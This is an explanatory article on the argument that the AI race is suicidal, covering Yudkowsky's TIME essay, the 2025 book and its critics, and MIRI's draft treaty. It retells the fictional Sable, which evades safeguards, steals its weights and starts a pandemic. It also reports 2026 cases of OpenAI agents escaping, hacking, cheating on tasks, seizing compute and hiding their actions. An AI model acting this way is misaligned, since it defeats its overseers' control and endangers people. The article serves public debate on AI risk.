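# The AI race as suicidal: Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI and PauseAI

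## Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in TIME and the claim that nobody can win the race

The AI race is the competition between companies, and between states, to be first to build more capable artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the campaign group PauseAI hold that nobody can win it, whereas most public argument is about who should. They argue that the race is leading to machines that would kill everyone, including the people who build them, and that governments therefore have to stop it. Yudkowsky made this argument to general readers in a March 2023 essay for the American magazine TIME.

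Yudkowsky is a decision theorist. He studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure of the outcome. According to the author's note to his *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he leads research at MIRI and has worked on AI alignment since 2001. MIRI is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that he helped found in 2000.

Superintelligence, in this debate, means AI that substantially outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Alignment is hard partly because engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. Training is a very large computation that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and engineers cannot read those numbers well enough to tell what the model would pursue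 once it was much cleverer than the people testing it. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) sets out MIRI's position that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. The TIME essay only outlines this argument, which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made at length in a 2025 book.

### The six-month letter

Yudkowsky wrote the essay in response to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. Two days later,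 the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they were not asking for an end to AI research or for the withdrawal of products already on the market.

The letter had already complained about racing. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* quotes its description of laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race". Bengio, a pioneer of the field and the founder of the Mila institute in Quebec, signed, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, but there had been no pause. Max Tegmark, the physicist who had organized the letter, had not expected it to make executives stop. He told The Guardian (2023) that they could not stop because they were caught in a "race to the bottom".

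Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He respected the people who had, and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but in his TIME essay he argued that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. It concerned "human-competitive" AI, whereas he thought the trouble would begin when AI became smarter than people. He also thought a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing.

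Yudkowsky argued that a six-month pause was too short, partly because of how long safety work could take. The field had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals to the models of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense of "not killing literally everyone", could take at least half as long. He offered little support for this estimate, which is a guess by analogy. His stronger argument was that engineers normally learn from their failures, but the first serious failure with a superhuman system would leave nobody alive to learn. He compared fighting such a system to the 11th century fighting the 21st. He suggested that an AI initially confined to computers could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and so gain a foothold in the physical world. If somebody built a superhuman AI under the conditions of 2023, he expected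 every human being and all other life on Earth to die soon afterwards. He thought survival was possible in principle, but it would take precision, preparation and new scientific insight, and he saw none of these at the leading companies. OpenAI planned to have a future AI do the alignment work, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all.

Why, then, do people who fear the outcome keep working toward it? Yudkowsky's answer is that many researchers privately expect a catastrophe, but each of them reasons that the others will go on regardless, so quitting would change nothing. He calls this a collective action problem and asks the rest of humanity to step in and solve it. His demands follow from that:

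- Stop all new large training runs, worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for governments or militaries.
- Shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train their most powerful models.
- Put a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and move it down over the years, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.
- Make multinational agreements immediately, so that the forbidden work does not move to another country.
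- Track all GPUs sold.
- If a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".
- Make it explicit in diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear states will run some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

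Yudkowsky considered one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology. Such a system could not be trained on internet text, and its makers would have to stop training it before it began to talk or plan. He would drop the exception if it complicated matters. His proposal amounts to a worldwide halt with no end date, whereas the letter's signatories had wanted a pause of fixed length. He did not think any government would adopt it. "I expect that we all die," he wrote two days later, in a note since appended to the essay.

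### Why it would be suicide and not an arms race

Yudkowsky's essay says that anyone who talks of arms races is a fool, and that superintelligence is a technology with "no true owner" that would kill people in the United States and China alike. It does not use the word "suicide"; the phrase "suicide race" is Tegmark's. Tegmark's *Don't Look Up* (2023) describes the contest between nations for dominance in AI as a suicide race that benefits only the resulting superintelligence. He repeated the phrase in November 2024 at a technology conference in Lisbon, where he said that whoever gets there first "is going to lose control to this future machine species" (Web Summit, *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI*). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Speaking to a reporter at the same event, he likened losing control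 to walking off a cliff (Davies, 2024, *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*).

A toy model helps to separate the two kinds of race. It is only an illustration, and neither Yudkowsky nor Tegmark proposed it. Two states each decide whether to build superintelligence or abstain. If one builds alone and everybody survives, the builder gains W and the other state loses L. If both build and survive, or if both abstain, they are level and each gets 0. If anyone builds, extinction follows with probability p and costs each state C. The expected payoffs to the first state are then:

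| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstain** | 0 | −(1 − p)L − pC |
| **Build** | (1 − p)W − pC | −pC |

If the rival abstains, a state does better by building only when (1 − p)W is larger than pC, or equivalently when p is below W/(W + C). With W = 1 and C = 10, that threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If the rival builds, the risk of extinction exists anyway, and the state still does better by building, because it avoids a loss of (1 − p)L by keeping up.

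Below the threshold, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better to build, whatever the other does, and both end up with −pC when they could have had 0. That is an ordinary arms race, wasteful and dangerous, but with a prize that a state could rationally want. Above the threshold, building alone has a negative expected value even for the winner, so neither state has a reason to cheat if each trusts the other to abstain. But it is also stable for both to build, because a state that sees its rival building still prefers not to fall behind. Which of these outcomes occurs depends on trust and verification.

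How much trust it takes depends on p. If L is also 1 and p is 10%, a state should abstain only if it sees at least a 90% chance that its rival will abstain too. If p is 50%, a 10% chance is enough. So the more dangerous both governments believe the technology to be, the less reliable their inspections need to be. Yudkowsky puts p close to 1, where the prize W hardly affects the calculation.

Tegmark's forecast in Lisbon depends on governments being above the threshold and noticing it. He argued that the Chinese and American governments both like their power and would not let a domestic company lose control of such a machine. Each would impose safety standards at home, and the two would then press the rest of the world into a moratorium until somebody had solved the control problem. Yudkowsky thought the danger was greater and was much less hopeful that anyone would act on it.

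The model leaves out a good deal, above all that rivals may disagree about p. Suppose one government puts it at 2% and the other at 60%. The first will build regardless. The second, seeing this, does slightly better by building too, although it thinks the result will probably be everyone's death. Inspections do not help, since the first government has nothing to hide. Disagreement on this scale is real. *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, an essay that TIME ran about two months after Yudkowsky's, draws on a survey of more than 550 AI researchers. Nearly half of them gave at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence, if built, would have "extremely bad" effects such as extinction, and the rest gave less. According to Bensinger and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has put the risk at 10% within twenty years and, on another occasion, at more than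 50%.

The numbers for W and C are also arbitrary. If C is 100, the threshold falls to about 1%, and if somebody values victory as highly as survival, it rises to 50%. The value of p isn't fixed either. The second TIME essay lists things that would change it: how much safer a slower pace would be, whether one side's precautions protect the other, and how much an extra competitor raises the danger. It compares the race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints because he trusts himself to sprint more carefully than Bob. The decision also often isn't made by a state. A founder or investor may count all of W as a personal gain while bearing only a small part of C, which makes racing look attractive at levels of risk that a government ought to refuse.

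### The dispute over airstrikes

Disagreement about p also explains why Yudkowsky's list ends with the use of force. A government that thinks the danger is small will not hold back out of caution, so somebody else has to make building AI worse for it than not building it.

Critics, some of whom share the fear of extinction, thought this reckless. They argued that a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would take the demand as blackmail. The United States would hardly dismantle OpenAI because China threatened to bomb Silicon Valley, and there is no obvious reason to expect China or Russia to give in to a similar threat. The coalition would then either back down, having gained nothing, or strike and risk a nuclear war because one man was nearly certain about a machine that does not exist. Some critics granted that the policy made sense if doom was almost certain, but they did not believe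 it was. They pointed out that a world frightened enough to consider such strikes would also be willing to use sanctions, cut off chip supplies and spend far more on alignment.

Yudkowsky replied within two days, in notes that now accompany the text of the TIME essay. He wrote that law rests on force, and that he had been frank about the treaty's drawbacks so that people could argue they outweighed its benefits. He said he meant that the allies should destroy the data center even if its owner threatened to answer with nuclear weapons. He denied proposing nuclear strikes and said he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He conceded that most treaties bind only those who sign them and that striking an outsider would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent.

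Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), written after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid, because it comes from a short list of authorities with known rules, from violence that they can't. He argues that attacks by individuals are useless as well as wrong, since other companies would buy the same chips and carry on. As an example of state force, he says that if North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, diplomats should tell it plainly that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike, but would accept the risk. Commenters on the essay brought up an older podcast remark in which he had imagined a treaty that provided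 for the use of nuclear weapons. One of them also quoted his retraction: "I recant and apologize for that phrasing".

This answers the charge that he wanted a nuclear first strike, or vigilantes. It also partly answers the complaint about one person's estimate, because no strike would happen until several governments shared that estimate. The hard case is still a Russia or a China that stayed outside the agreement and thought the danger imaginary. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1981, and North Korea is weak enough for a joint American and Chinese threat to be believable, so neither example shows much about such a country. MIRI's later draft treaty has its own rules on the use of force.

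### At the White House and among readers

The essay came up at the White House press briefing on March 30, 2023, the day after it appeared. A reporter told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert from MIRI was predicting that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies the reporter as its correspondent Peter Doocy and the expert as Yudkowsky. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter in the room. Jean-Pierre answered that "a comprehensive process" was under way, referred to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights from the previous October, and ended with "Thank you for the drama."

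Ordinary readers seem to have taken the essay more seriously, at least immediately after reading it. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, tested seven news items on 350 American adults recruited through the survey platform Prolific, with fifty people for each item. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading or watching. According to the group's *AI X-risk in the News*, awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction rose in 48% of the essay's readers, compared with 52% for an item from The Economist and around 30% for two from Fox News. Readers' average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 11 points, more than for any other item, and their concern rose by 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 10.

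Each item had fifty readers, so the gap between 48% and 52% is two people, and the ranking means little. The general upward shift is more believable, but the observatory measured it immediately after exposure, in people who could probably guess the survey's purpose.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* also reported answers about policy. Across all the items, the share who wanted laboratories to pause for six months rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who wanted the government to impose a pause if they did not rose from 22% to 35%. Yudkowsky's readers became more likely to vote in a referendum on a temporary pause, by 1.5 points out of 10, which tied for the largest rise for any item. This measured turnout, not how they would have voted. Nobody asked them about an indefinite halt or airstrikes. One commenter warned that people on Prolific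 are more liberal and better educated than Americans in general.

The Existential Risk Observatory has kept asking Americans to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century. In December 2022, 7% included AI. The figure was 12% in April 2023, a few weeks after the essay and a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and 34% in the latest survey, from 2026. The group calls its method rough and does not put much weight on the exact number. It tentatively attributes the recent rise to faster progress in AI and a summer of news about AI agents escaping their makers' control.

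## The 2025 book's argument for extinction and the objections to it

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025. They expect that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and about as little understanding of AI as people have now. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) points out that they are not worried about the systems that existed when they wrote, and that they spend little time on dates. They also don't claim that nobody could ever build a superintelligence safely. But because their thesis covers "any company or group", it implies that being careful or well-meaning would not save the winner of the AI race.

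The book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025), and The New Yorker counted it among the best books of the year so far. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) was more mixed. It noted that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but acknowledged that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right.

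### From training to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that engineers train AI systems without being able to read the result. They call the systems "grown, not crafted" and compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will shape its behavior.

They then argue that training a system to succeed makes it behave as if it wanted things, whether or not it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and lays traps, and "wanting to win" describes this behavior well. AI companies are deliberately working toward agents that pursue goals on their own, because such agents are useful and sell well.

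An AI may end up pursuing goals other than the ones its makers rewarded. Natural selection favored humans who survived and had children, and the result was a species that craves ice cream and Doritos. A taste for sugar and fat helped people survive when food was scarce, but stopped helping once there were supermarkets. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might acquire a messy set of drives that produces helpful behavior during training but quite different behavior once it has options it didn't have in training.

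Few such goals would have any place for people. The book compares such an AI's interest in human flourishing to people's interest in making sure that every house contains a prime number of stones, which nobody objects to but nobody bothers to do. It considers and rejects five reasons a superintelligence might keep humans around: they might be useful, they might be worth trading with, some altered version of them might be useful, they might make good pets, or the AI might not care enough to kill them.

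They expect humanity to do about as well in a conflict as a cavalry regiment of 1825 would against a modern army. A superintelligence could use science that nobody has discovered yet, and it could copy itself in minutes. It would also think much faster, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, as Bensinger and colleagues note.

So the goals have to be right beforehand. In a chapter called "A Cursed Problem", Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task with three kinds of engineering. A fault in a space probe often shows up only after launch. A nuclear reaction can run away faster than a reactor's operators can respond. Computer security has to hold against an attacker looking for the one case its designers missed, and here the attacker could be the AI itself. They conclude that the problem is far beyond humanity's present knowledge and skill.

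Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If the argument for extinction had four independent steps, each 90% likely, the conclusion would be about 66% likely. To reach 99.5%, each step would have to be nearly 99.9% certain. The authors could fairly reply that the steps are not independent, since several of them rest on the same ignorance of how these systems work. Even so, doubt about a single step is enough to reduce near certainty to a serious risk, and several of the book's critics want to show no more than that.

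### The story of Sable

Three chapters tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that has just finished training. It gets around its safeguards, steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that training produced) and runs the copy where nobody is watching. It gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Then it improves itself until it is superintelligent, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and sends probes into space.

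Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to make the threat concrete, but their argument does not depend on events happening this way. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares has compared his confidence to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where he is sure who would win but less sure which piece would give checkmate. He also thinks a real escaped AI would probably be quicker than Sable.

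Kraus thinks the story makes things too easy for Sable. Its makers do no real safety testing, even though it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, and hundreds of companies adopt it just as uncritically. Intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its cyberattacks, and the plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Each obstacle Sable gets past suggests a stronger safeguard, such as tighter security around the weights or stricter rules at the laboratories. A story like this can show that a route to extinction exists, but it gives little indication of how likely an AI is to complete it.

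### A ladder in the dark

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why companies would build such an AI by comparing them to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays more than the one below it, except the top one, which kills everybody, and no climber can see which rung that is.

In the two-state model of the race, building superintelligence was a single decision. On the ladder, each company decides only whether to climb one more rung, so nobody ever has to decide to build the machine that kills everyone. If the fatal rung is equally likely to be any of the next ten, the first step brings a great deal of money at a 10% risk of death, but climbing all ten is certain to be fatal. A company that stops gives up the money and is no safer if its rivals keep climbing.

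Some AI developers are themselves frightened of what they are building. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, according to Gioino. Warnings have not reliably stopped them, and may have encouraged a few. The sympathetic *Book Review If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares admit their earlier efforts often went badly. It jokes that a founder who hears such a warning decides that anything so dangerous must be important, and that they had better build it before somebody else does.

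### Is there only one try?

The book's argument assumes that engineers can learn nothing useful about the most dangerous AI from weaker ones. Collier disputes this in *More Was Possible*, a review published in the magazine Asterisk in September 2025. Collier also worries about superintelligent AI, but thinks the book's claim that humanity gets "one shot at the real test" depends on a fast takeoff, a sharp jump from subhuman to superhuman ability. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, engineers can study and correct systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous one, and they get many tries. By Collier's count, the idea of a jump gets only two sentences in the book's introduction, and the book never defends it. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but in Collier's view it had already spent plenty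 of time there.

Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. He is partly right. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first system able to kill everyone, and nobody will have tested an AI in that position before. An AI that behaves well because people would catch it misbehaving has a reason to act differently once they can't, whether AI took two years or twenty to reach that point. The book's online supplement compares relying on earlier tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth.

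But this shows only that the last test is a new one, and engineers sometimes pass new tests. NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, in 1976, succeeded because much of what its engineers had learned on Earth carried over, though other landers have crashed. How much carries over from one generation of AI to the next is an empirical question, and more is likely to carry over when the generations are close together. There may be only one try even if AI improves without a sudden jump, but in that case failure is not nearly certain.

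MIRI makes a fuller case for a jump in its other writing. Bensinger and colleagues point out that in the board game Go, AI went from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best within a year. They also expect AI to speed up its own improvement, since engineers can change software much faster than evolution can change a brain. Go has fixed rules and an exact score, though, so it may be a poor guide to how fast an AI would master politics or laboratory science.

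### Help from weaker machines

Kraus argues that perhaps the most important reason for optimism is that people could use AI to work on alignment, with each generation helping to make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help researchers see what goes on inside a model, but reply that seeing a problem doesn't mean being able to fix it. They think an AI clever enough to invent a real solution would be too dangerous to trust. They also say that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right.

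This last claim matters most. A mathematician can often check a proof he could never have found, and if alignment were like that, an untrustworthy AI could still do useful work. Kraus calls the claim rather bold and finds it hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to have good ideas and tame enough not to kill anyone. That judgment seems fair, but it falls well short of a plan, because somebody would still have to know that the AI was tame.

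Kraus also doubts that a misaligned AI would necessarily win. Cheap, fast models could check everything a more powerful one writes for signs of scheming, and by the time a superintelligence appeared, there might be billions of other capable AI agents with reasons to oppose it. The authors answer that humans would not know how to keep those agents on their side either, so the machines might make a deal with each other that excludes people. Kraus replies with the good point that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent a conspiracy that large.

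Other critics dispute the step from wrong goals to extinction. 80,000 Hours lists several of these critics in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the page for a video that retells the Sable story. The philosopher Will MacAskill says in his mini-review that the book conflates misalignment with catastrophic misalignment. An AI might fall short of its makers' intentions in many ways without wanting to take over the world. Similarly, Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Evolution is also an inexact parallel because, as Kraus notes, it had no engineer who could stop the process, look at the result, set a clever test and change the procedure.

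Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a superintelligence has options no test can give it, and that small differences between what it wants and what people want would then become very large. The two sides disagree about whether those differences stay small as the system gets more powerful. The polite behavior of chatbots cannot settle this disagreement, because chatbots have had little power to misuse.

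### What would count against the argument?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu think no evidence could count against the book's argument. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they treat the book as the closest thing to a canonical case for doom, and complain that it makes no predictions anyone could check before the catastrophe. A user of the forum LessWrong reposted the essay with objections as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. The three run an AI company, Mechanize, and their essay opens with the accusation that their work will destroy the world, so they have a strong interest in whether the book is right.

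Collier, who has no such company to defend, similarly complains that the book uses facts when they support its argument and falls back on pure reason when they don't. The book treats the fact that AI is grown as evidence that its values will be alien, but Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design AI by hand. The book also cites Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up Roose's marriage, as an example of training that produced strange behavior. It doesn't mention that companies then made such outbursts very rare in products with hundreds of millions of users.

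Soares's chess comparison is the obvious defense, since one can be confident about who will win a game without being able to predict a single move. That confidence is justified for Magnus Carlsen because he has a long record against weaker players. Superintelligence has no such record, so the comparison explains how Yudkowsky and Soares could be so sure but doesn't justify their confidence.

On the ladder, safe steps can make it less likely that a fatal rung exists while making the next step more dangerous. Suppose a climber gives even odds that there is no fatal rung, and otherwise thinks it equally likely to be any of the next ten. The first step has a 5% chance of killing everyone. After five safe steps, the probability that a fatal rung exists has fallen from 50% to 33%, but the risk of the sixth step is nearly 7%, because there are fewer places left for the rung to be.

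These figures are invented, and a climber who expected most of the danger on the early rungs would get a different result. But they show how both sides can have a point. Every more capable model that does no great harm is some evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, but may not be a reason to think the next one is safe. Better evidence would come from checking whether the methods that align one generation of models keep working on the next.

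### The agents of 2026

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), published on September 16, the book's anniversary, reviews the year's events. In May, AI agents started to break loose inside OpenAI, and they soon reached the internet. By July they were hacking other companies. Large groups of them coordinated to cheat on their tasks and to get hold of computing resources. OpenAI did not give a public account until the end of July, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien write that things turned out to be much worse than OpenAI had implied. Gioino adds that many of the agents in the July attack tried to hide what they had done. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

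Yudkowsky and Soares think much of this fits their book's argument. Nobody designed the agents to behave like this. They acquired resources and concealed their actions because that helped them achieve their goals. The companies that made them found out too late to prevent it, then continued building more capable AI.

A critic can point to the same events and say that the agents failed. People discovered and stopped them, and as far as anyone knows they did no lasting harm. Their motive, cheating on a task, is also closer to a lazy student's than to an alien mind's. And people noticed what was happening, unlike in the story of Sable. Anthropic had announced a program in April to prevent damage from its models' hacking ability, and by the autumn the press was reporting on misbehaving agents. Kraus had predicted that visible trouble would come before superintelligence, and it did, although the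 public knew nothing about it for more than two months.

Both readings are reasonable, because the incidents support some steps of the argument much more than others. They make it much harder to deny that training can produce agents that work against their makers' wishes, but they provide very little evidence about whether a far more capable system would want everyone dead or be able to kill everyone.

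In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. If so, the lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence that alignment works, and companies are racing to remove the main protection by making models more capable. METR's review doesn't show that alignment will fail, and it covered existing models, which the book's thesis is not about.

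Soares told an interviewer that autumn that he saw a better than even chance that humanity had less than a decade left, though he did not think extinction was inevitable. Gioino reports that the July attack had given Soares hope. It had illustrated parts of his argument in public, apparently without lasting harm, at a time when most people who worried about AI were worried about their jobs.

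## MIRI's turn to policy in 2024 and its draft treaty

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He came to think this was completely wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on alignment. It began its last big research push in 2017, and by the end of 2020 Soares had written that the push had largely failed.

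In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that MIRI would put policy and communications ahead of research. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its staff had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to restrain frontier development for a very long time. ChatGPT had made people more willing to listen. Yudkowsky's essay was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their probability of doom. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked worse. One colleague dissented in the announcement, arguing that MIRI was better at research and should not count on much regulation within one to three years, and nearly three years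 later no government has stopped frontier training.

In its communications strategy, published in May, MIRI (2024) set out to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It expected normal political bargaining to reduce any adequate law to a useless compromise, so it chose to state its whole view bluntly and leave coalition-building to other groups. In the meantime, it asked governments and laboratories to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt development if they later decided to.

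MIRI wants superintelligence eventually, and wrote in its strategy that it would be tragic never to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They would first make humans more intelligent, perhaps by uploading (copying a human mind onto a computer), and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Soares thinks regulators could more easily judge whether such a project had succeeded than whether an AI was safe. Readers of the announcement objected that uploading seemed many decades away, and that an uploaded person thinking at enormous speed could also make a fatal mistake.

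### What the draft treaty would ban

In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body under the council would run inspections. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". It limits the computing used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

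The limits use two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total number used in a training run measures the run's scale. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report it in advance, with code and data; use only approved methods; get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
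| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training ("post-training") of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Keep it at a declared, monitored site, starting within 120 days |

Companies could keep running the models they already had, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much computing to train as the draft would allow, and MIRI's *Summary* implies that GPT-4 took more than ten times as much. Scher and colleagues call their limits best guesses. They set them low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and exceeding it may be irreversible.

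The limit of 16 unmonitored chips follows from the limits on training. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, somebody with 16 of them, worth half a million dollars, could reach 10²² FLOP, where training starts to require approval, in about a week. They would have to train in secret for about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts. Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggested a stricter limit of eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, which would roughly double these times.

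### Why the treaty also restricts research

Better algorithms would steadily weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 16 chips two years to train today would take them eight months a year from now and nine days after four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold on its own. To keep up, the coalition would have to lower its limits until they covered home computers. Scher and colleagues are not sure anyone could monitor home computers, and they think nobody should.

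The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. It allows research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease. But much of the restricted research needs very little hardware. A follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026), cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations behind two leading models. These innovations took around 10²¹ FLOP, which eight chips can do in a day and a half. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

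Inspectors would have to watch people as well as chips, and Scher lists 28 ways to help them do so. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the best ways to find secret projects, and that automated code checks are the best way to monitor known companies. Inspectors could also check training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, so that a secret group that invented a better algorithm could not use it in the largest data centers.

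Scher guesses that making such research illegal would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, which is also an assumption, the erosion that would otherwise take four years would take at least forty.

Both also depend on humans doing the research. Once AI can do most of it, a secret data center no longer needs a staff of rare experts, and Scher considers such data centers the hardest problem. The 2025 draft mostly controls training, because it was not obvious that running the models available that August could speed up AI research much. That assumption is now harder to defend. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Scher and colleagues had warned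 that a treaty signed after models could speed up research would also have to control how people used them. A treaty negotiated now would probably have to be more intrusive than the published one.

### Inspections, force and withdrawal

A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for an inspection. But the council acts only by consensus, so as drafted, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, whose work the draft explicitly protects.

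Members would normally begin by imposing sanctions and visa bans on violators and outsiders and appealing to the UN Security Council. Article XII lets a member, as a last resort, sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military action. The member must publicly say what it is attacking and when it will stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members agree not to treat the attack as aggression. The authors cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

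These rules make force more predictable than in Yudkowsky's TIME essay, and they put Washington and Beijing on the same side. They don't resolve what to do about a nuclear-armed country that stays out, because only countries that join promise not to retaliate. Iraq in 1981 and Iran aren't precedents for that case, since neither had nuclear weapons.

A member may leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterward it remains a possible target under Article XII, so in practice the ban would still apply to it.

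Otherwise the treaty has no end date. MIRI suggests that leaders might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of several years' success, experts agreed that their methods worked on superintelligence, and the world had a jointly monitored project to build it.

### Is a 10% risk enough?

Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence, but Scher and colleagues base their argument on a 10% chance. Many people in the field accept a similar figure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10% to 25%. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Scher and colleagues point out that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times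 less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

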